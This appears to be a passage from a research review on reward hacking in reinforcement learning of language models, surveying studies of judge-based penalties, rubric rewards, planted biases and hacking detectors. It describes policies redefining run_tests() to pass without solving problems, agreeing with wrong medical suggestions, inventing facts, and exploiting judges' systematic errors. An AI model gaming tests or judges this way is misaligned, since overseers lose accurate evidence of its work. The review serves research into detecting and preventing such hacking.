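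Finding hacks in a fixed collection is easier than discouraging them in a policy that is still learning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the harder task in three environments where Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to hack without any prompting or preparation. They used GRPO with 16 answers per question and repeated every condition ten times, reordering the training data each time.

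In the coding environment, the policy solves programming problems and earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3.0 more for passing the tests. The prompt mentions that a function, `run_tests()`, will check the program. If the policy's code defines a function with that name, that function replaces the real one, and the program can pass without solving the problem. With no judge, the policy came to rely on this in all ten runs on the standard set of problems.

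Wong and colleagues then added a judge, Qwen3 235B, which read each answer and scored it from 0 to 10 for hacking. They described the tests to the judge in general terms, did not mention the loophole, and told it to consider what the code does and disregard what the policy claims. The policy lost 3.0 points when an answer scored above a threshold meant to flag no more than 5% of honest answers. In most runs, the policy still learned to hack. On average, the finished policies were only slightly better at programming than before training, and far worse than policies trained with the loophole closed.

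Wong and colleagues also simulated judges to test how much the judge's accuracy mattered. They took the true labels, which a program can work out in this environment, and randomly flipped some to leave 90%, 70% or 50% correct. The 90% and 70% versions matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the policy's programming skill. The real detectors included language-model judges and probes, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity.

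They explain the effect of a 90% judge by comparing what the policy can expect to earn in each way. A hack earns 3.5 and loses 3.0 nine times out of ten:

hacking = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and, about 35% of the time, 3.0 for passing. The judge wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten:

honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty receives more reward, so training should favour it. The next table repeats the calculation for other judges, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

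| Judge | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Expected reward, hacking | Expected reward, honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

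On these figures, hacking and honesty earn about the same reward under Qwen3 235B, which helps to explain why that judge had so little effect. But by the same arithmetic, it should have done better than the simulated judge with 70% accuracy, under which hacking earns twice as much reward as honesty, and it did not. The simulated judge's errors stay random throughout training. Policies can adapt to a real judge's systematic errors, so the error rates measured beforehand no longer hold.

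The results with real judges support this reading. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate, at 85.2% and 85.7%. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though they tested only four judges. Letting a judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B and made GLM 5.1 worse.

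The judges' failures were also correlated. On policies trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. A developer who used a new judge to check the first at the end of training would have missed much of the same hacking.

### How hard to penalise

The size of the penalty matters as well as the accuracy of the judge. Suppose that a group of four answers contains a hack, an honest program that passes and two honest programs that fail, and that the judge catches the hack and makes no mistakes. Using the rewards of the coding environment, GRPO would make these adjustments:

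| Treatment of the hack | Hack | Honest, passes | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 6 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 |
| Answer dropped from training | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |

With a penalty of 1.5, training still encourages hacks that the judge catches, because they earn more than the failures around them. A penalty of 3 gives a caught hack the same reward as an honest failure, and a penalty of 6 gives it a much lower one.

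Wong and colleagues tried all of these treatments. Penalties that were small, or that came from a detector with a strict threshold, failed to stop the hacking. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed it better, but they can outweigh the reward for solving problems and leave the policy little incentive to solve them. With penalties of up to 6 that rose with the detector's score, 40% of the runs degenerated and the policy stopped producing correct programs. Those runs used probes as detectors. The judges' penalties were too similar in size for Wong and colleagues to tell whether they followed the same pattern.

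Dropping flagged answers avoids the risk, since the policy learns nothing from a dropped answer. It helped with probes but not with judges. Even with a perfect detector, hacking emerged in four of ten runs. The detector removed answers that replaced the tests without solving the problem, but it kept correct programs that also replaced the tests. Training continued to reward those programs, so replacing the tests became more common. A penalty might have trained the policy not to replace the tests at all. The result also matters for how developers word the judge's instructions, because a judge told to flag only fake solutions will not flag tampering when the program works.

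Wong and colleagues recommend a lenient threshold, at which the judge flags more hacks but also more honest work. People usually want to avoid flagging honest work, but in the paper's environments the added protection was worth the false alarms.

### Easier problems

The earlier arithmetic used a 35% success rate for honest attempts, roughly the level at which hacking usually began. Before training, the policy solved 20% of the standard problems. At that rate, an honest attempt under the 90% judge has an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.8, the same as a hack. At a 49% success rate, the expected reward is 1.67.

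This predicts that easier problems should make a policy less likely to hack, and they did. Wong and colleagues assembled training sets of equal size on which the untrained policy succeeded 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. With no judge, every run on the hardest set learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and the policies that did hack ended up about four points better at solving problems. Doubling the training length on the easiest set changed the results little, so the easier problems probably did more than delay the hacking. Similarly, in Lyu and colleagues' experiments on exposure, policies exploited their judge only on hard problems.

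A developer can't train on easy problems alone, but adding some to the mixture costs less than replacing the hard ones.

### Where hacking returned to its earlier level

The other two environments have no ordinary tests. In the medical one, the policy answers a patient's question, to which Wong and colleagues added a leading question suggesting a diagnosis. Half of these suggestions were wrong. A model compared each answer with a physician's and gave 1.0 if the two agreed, or 0.5 if the answer was wrong but agreed with the patient. Policies learned to agree with wrong suggestions, although correct answers earned more.

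In the biography environment, the policy writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double. Policies trained in this environment learned to invent facts.

Judges recognised these hacks less often than replaced tests. Before training, Qwen3 235B caught 14.1% of the flattering answers and 29.4% of the invented biographies, compared with 67.3% of the coding hacks. Similarly, judges in TRACE detected mechanical cheating better than cheating that depends on meaning.

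Wong and colleagues then applied the lessons of the coding experiments by combining a lower threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge. In the medical environment, the rate of hacking fell by 23.2 points, to that of policies trained without the loophole, with no loss of medical accuracy. In the biography environment, it fell by 86.2 points, which eliminated the hacking. The original judge had not reduced hacking there, and the lower threshold and stronger judge accounted for most of the improvement. They describe the best results as a return to the rates before training.

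Stopping the hacking with the improved judge did not make the biographies as accurate as they could have been. The policy's average accuracy score was 0.23 before training. It fell to 0.11 in policies that hacked freely and rose to 0.32 in policies trained with the improved judge. Correcting the reward so that detail counted only once worked better, raising the score to 0.49.

Another reason for caution is that Wong and colleagues chose the threshold using examples of the same hacks, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have. They also trained only one small model, in environments where they already knew the loophole. Despite the medical result, they conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

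### What the judge is allowed to see

These studies differ partly because their judges received different evidence. EvilGenie's judge never saw the tests, for example, and the user's approval misled the judges on TRACE. In the biography environment, a separate model checked each claim against Wikipedia to compute the reward, but the judge that looked for hacking received only the prompt and the answer, so it had to recognise invented facts without a reference. For code, the kind of evidence used in *hacktrace* looks best, because a program can establish whether the agent changed the tests and leave the judge to decide whether the change was legitimate.

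Judges of agents can often also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning could show whether an agent stored a table of primes for speed or to pass the tests. But if the reward depends on the content of the reasoning, the policy may learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly, and people who read it to detect misbehaviour would lose a source of evidence.

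OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that graders penalise attempts to exploit the training environment and that automated graders not see the chain of thought. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses recent OpenAI models for which some graders saw the chain of thought during training.

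The restriction makes judging by purpose harder, because the judge must infer what the agent was trying to do from what it did. That may be acceptable when the judgment is used as reward. Wong and colleagues' policy wrote no chain of thought, so all their results come from judges that saw only the finished answer. A separate monitor that doesn't affect the reward can still read the reasoning and alert people to a hack that the judge missed.

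### Tests first, then a judge

For programming tasks with clear descriptions, these studies support running tests first and having a judge examine the work that passes. The tests reject broken programs with little compute, including many that cheat badly, and if only a fifth of the attempts pass, the judge has to read only that fifth. The judge then looks for what tests tend to miss, such as a heuristic that happens to fit every hidden input. Neither grader is designed to catch everything, and half-integrated programs like those in SpecBench would still need broader hidden tests.

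The evidence is weaker for repairs in large projects, where judges miss more hacks and a false-alarm rate of a few percent can produce more false alarms than there are real hacks. The evidence for using a judge alone is weaker still, since no experiment here trained a coding policy without tests. A judge's flags are also useful outside the reward, because each one may point to a loophole that an engineer can close. In the coding and biography environments, the policies did best once the loophole was gone.

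## Whether rubric scores still track quality after training

Many tasks have no tests, so a rubric judge supplies the whole reward. Supporters of rubrics expect specific criteria to keep the judge accurate while the policy learns, but sceptics expect the policy to learn to meet the criteria without doing better work. A rising reward fits both views, so researchers have to grade the policy's answers during training with judges that don't contribute to its reward.

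*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, examines whether rubric scores still track quality after training. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Three of the six also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, so this evidence against rubric rewards comes partly from people who helped develop them.

### One policy and two training judges

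Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else. The weak-judge setup closely matches the main experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

The reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge, but their verdicts never affected the reward. Any difference between their scores and the training judge's therefore comes from the judges, not the rubric.

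Before training, the researchers compared several candidate judges with the majority verdict of the reference judges. The table gives the share of criteria on which each candidate agreed with that verdict, and the share that the candidate marked as met but the reference judges did not.

| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
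| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

A developer who looked only at these figures might accept GPT-4o-mini for medical prompts, because it agrees with much stronger models on more than 80% of criteria and costs far less than GPT-OSS-120B.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and all the judges graded its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge marked as met now but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. They call these newly credited, and define

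exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

The next table applies this to four invented criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited 25 steps ago | Credited now | Reference judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes | Yes | All reject it |
| B | 5 | No | Yes | All accept it |
| C | 4 | No | Yes | All reject it |
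| D | 3 | No | Yes | Two reject it, one accepts it |

Criterion A doesn't count, because the policy had already earned that credit. B, C and D have a combined weight of 12, and only C, with a weight of 4, has three rejections, so the rate is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 7 ÷ 12, or 58%. Requiring three rejections makes the published rates low estimates, at least if the reference judges are right.

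Under GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A rising share of mistaken credit could be harmless on its own, because a constant rate of judging errors makes up more of a policy's new credit as real improvements run out. But scores from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, kept climbing after the reference scores had levelled off. In the medical run, the reference score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and ended at 0.36, so most of the later gains appeared only in the training judge's scores.

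Larger policies had the same problem. The researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models got higher reference scores, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, provided an outside check. The policy trained under the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at a quarter of the earlier gain, although their scores give about a fifth. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. On this measure, even the policy trained under the weak judge ended better than it started.

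### Three recurring errors

The researchers collected all 53,447 criteria that the training judges had credited and the reference judges had unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 explained each of the training judges' errors in one sentence, and the explanations fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented and use the earlier medical question about sodium bicarbonate.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
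|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends about 150 milliequivalents and explains why the first dose is only partial | The dose, with no explanation |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Warns that overcorrection is dangerous | Advice to give the dose slowly and repeat the blood test |
| Matching the topic and not the claim | 29.4% | Names low potassium as a risk of treatment | A remark that treatment can upset the body's chemistry |

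The judges' most common error was accepting a criterion when part of it was missing, even though their instructions told them to reject it. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training.

Errors in judging implied content are a problem for anyone who wants a judge to look past wording. A sensible person might credit an implied warning in a single answer, but when a judge does so over thousands of attempts, a policy can earn credit for vaguer and vaguer answers.

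### When the rubric misses the purpose

In the earlier experiments, every judge used the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three reference judges compare the untrained policy with the one trained under the strong judge, both with and without the rubric. On the medical prompts, the judges preferred the trained policy 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy 78.4% of the time without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric, the trained policy won with it and lost without it.

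The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The proposed explanation is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing something. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of facts, disclaimers or features of style, and 8.6% went to the absence of faults, such as false statements. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

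Suppose a rubric has 20 points, 18 for content and 2 for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer that covers 10 content points scores (10 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.60. A long answer that covers 15 content points but includes three false claims scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A judge that makes no mistakes will therefore score the long answer higher, and GRPO will train the model toward answers like it.

The evidence for this cause is correlational. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were wrong hardly changed, so the policy mostly made more errors by making more claims.

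*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric whose scores can diverge from answer quality. The question asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A short answer would do, and two of the 16 criteria reward brevity and focus. But others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", two synonyms for the condition used at least twice each, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A one-sentence answer with the right ages would fail most of the criteria.

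The judge applies the criteria as worded, so a long answer full of required phrases can meet them without helping the person who asked. The program that stored five lists of primes passed its tests in a similar way. In these experiments, the mismatch between what is rewarded and what is wanted is in the rubric instead of the tests. A more accurate judge doesn't fix this, because it only applies the rubric's wording more accurately.

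The size of the reversal is less certain, because the judges without the rubric also followed a written standard. Their instructions made conciseness one of the five qualities to rate and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it biases the judges against the kind of answers that rubric training produces.

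The rubrics in this experiment also came from RubricHub, a large machine-generated collection. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, which gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults. On HealthBench, the judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained policy, but the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on RubricHub.

### Whether adding up the criteria is to blame

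*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the harm comes from the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a serious failure with minor successes. It reports training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, also from RubricHub, with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scoring the results. The score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians and covering whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

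The trained policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor.

Judges who saw no rubric then compared the trained and untrained policies in four subjects. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained policy.

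| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal appeared again in medicine, but rubric training improved writing and probably dialogue. In science, the result depended entirely on which model judged. A rubric that rewards content may do little harm where people want more content, but a lot where they need one clearly stated decision.

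The medical experiments then changed one thing at a time. Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not change the decision score, which is evidence against length as the main cause of the loss. Keeping every criterion word for word, but giving credit only when a whole group of related criteria was met, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge rate the answer against the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits the earlier finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a single overall rating trained better policies than a weighted sum. Most of the loss remained in both cases, so missing criteria may well account for much of it.

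*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting a rubric into two to five groups, each with a failure clause describing something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Training with this method gave a decision score of 36.8, which was 10.8 points higher than ordinary rubric training but well below the untrained policy's 54.1.

Grouping can deny reward to partly correct answers. If the formula, dose and explanation in the bicarbonate question form one group, the dangerous answer that recommends all 780 milliequivalents gets zero reward, as it should, but so does the answer with the right formula and dose without an explanation. If every answer to a prompt misses something, all the rewards are zero and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

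A developer can check before training whether a rubric reward tracks quality by editing some answers and scoring them again. In one test on 300 clinical cases, adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

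Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a single known bias in the reward. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges, and

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if not. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see the ordinary score fall while the total rises.

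The four planted features were certain favoured words, a tone of friendly good wishes, self-praise and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on a set of instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, eight runs in total. The policy exploited the bias in six of them. They suggest that it didn't in the other two because the policy rarely produced the feature on those tasks, which fits the earlier finding that a policy exploits only the loopholes it already hits by chance.

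They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the total had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. They then compared these dates with an odds ratio measured in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For example, if 20 of 100 successful answers and 10 of 100 unsuccessful answers contain the feature, the odds are 20 to 80 (0.25) and 10 to 90 (about 0.11), which gives a ratio of 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

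| Tasks | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of tasks, the policy exploited a judge's bias toward a feature sooner when that feature was already correlated with good answers, probably because ordinary training reinforces the feature along with the good work. There were only six runs, but if the pattern holds, the first biases to cause trouble will be those toward features that look like signs of quality. One example is a comment explaining that a table of answers is there for speed, since good programs have similar comments.

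Once a bias had become established, it usually spread fast. The exception was the fixed layout, which the policy could produce only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8 and ordinary rubric training raised this to 47.4, but the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. The other two hacked policies scored 44.4 and 43.2, so a developer who compared them only with the untrained model would have seen an improvement. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language-model judge, some hacked policies' scores barely fell, possibly because that judge gave higher scores for the same features.

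Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it became common. Over the six runs, the better of two versions was off by 20 steps on average in estimating when hacking began. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps. A monitor that read the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals, without comparing steps, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs.

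The agent costs about five cents a run, almost nothing compared with training. However, all six test runs contained hacking, so the tests didn't measure how often it raises false alarms. The planted features also leave traces that are easy to count, unlike a slow loss of relevance or accuracy.

### Changing the rubric during training

Several teams have tried revising the rubric during training, so that the policy does not have the same target at every step. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the criteria at each step by comparing the policy's highest-scoring answer, which is the most likely to contain hacking, with a good answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the judge finds that the policy has met a criterion only superficially, it rewrites the criterion or adds a veto criterion that forbids the trick. Otherwise, it turns the main difference in quality between the two answers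 into a sharper criterion.

Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare the models' answers with GPT-4.1's. Their method was the only one whose win rate kept improving throughout training. The others included fixed rubrics and Online Rubrics, an earlier method that finds new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with a reference policy's.

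This may work because the judge can compare a response with the example answer as well as with the rubric. The method is therefore limited to tasks for which someone can supply a good answer. Qwen2.5-72B both set the rewards and checked for hacking, so any trick it misses even with the good answer for comparison will still be rewarded.

Yang and colleagues keep the rubric's wording but randomly drop a share of its criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO still compares them on equal terms. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as adding a tidy summary to meet "well-organized", then earns reward only some of the time.

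In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers on other benchmarks every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores for the model late in training.

| Share of criteria ignored | Medical | Science |
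|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Ignoring half the criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was worse than ignoring none, probably because what remained was too little to define a good answer.

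Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which improved the stronger judge's scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method of repairing defects in rubrics before training starts, and presents it as a complement to changes made during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check the criteria that a program can check, and shows the judge only as much of the context as each remaining criterion needs.

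### Criteria for what to avoid

If rubrics give too little weight to faults, adding criteria that penalise them might help. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The pitfall criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* did not help, but they were based on a model's guesses, made before training began, about which faults would appear.

Rubric scores are more likely to keep tracking quality when the criteria are written after the mistakes appear. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, the DR Tulu method adds negative rules during training as new forms of reward hacking emerge. The prohibitions in CARE work the same way.

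In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, failure clauses changed rubric scores even before training. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer, the ordinary rubric reward rose by 0.3 points because no criterion forbade it. With grouped criteria and failure clauses, the reward fell by 5.8 points. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2 points, so this rubric penalised the fault its clauses described much more than the loss of the most important content.

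### A stopping signal from the policy itself

If reward hacking grows late in training, a developer could stop earlier. The training judge's scores can't show when to stop because they keep rising, and running three frontier judges at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap.

The policy first writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then measure how probable the policy itself finds those answers, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without:

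gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Suppose that early in training the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.7 and the other stays the same, the gap shrinks from −0.4 to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write with the rubric in view.

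The answers written with the rubric make a good target. The reference judges gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 when it could see the criteria, about twice the best score it reached without them after training under the weak judge.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in reference scores. In the weak-judge medical runs with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stopping at the signal lost at most 0.13% in reference score, while following the training judge to the end lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so the signal gave a better stopping point but only a small gain.

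The signal also can't detect a flaw in the rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned what the rubric rewards. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on the signal would have kept training the medical policy. But judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the medical policy from that stage.

### How far to trust the reference judges

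The reference judges are also language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro F1, which averages performance on passes and fails. The researchers say this is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar material, though the answers came from older GPT-4 models and the rubrics from a different source.

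On the same test, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, as high as the reference judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only a few points further from the experts than the reference judges were. Some cases counted as exploitation may therefore be ones where the experts would have sided with the weak judge, or where the frontier models share a mistake.

Yang and colleagues partly answer this worry. A judge that is always a little too harsh would lower the whole curve by a constant amount, so it couldn't make the curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. They concede that a judge whose errors change with the policy's answers could produce this pattern, and they cite the answers themselves as further evidence. Late in training, the policy's science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

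Neither study of the reversal had clinicians choose between the trained and untrained policies' answers, so that result rests on models' judgments of medical advice. Most of the policies had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. All of the policies wrote answers to questions or instructions, and none had to carry out a long task with tools.
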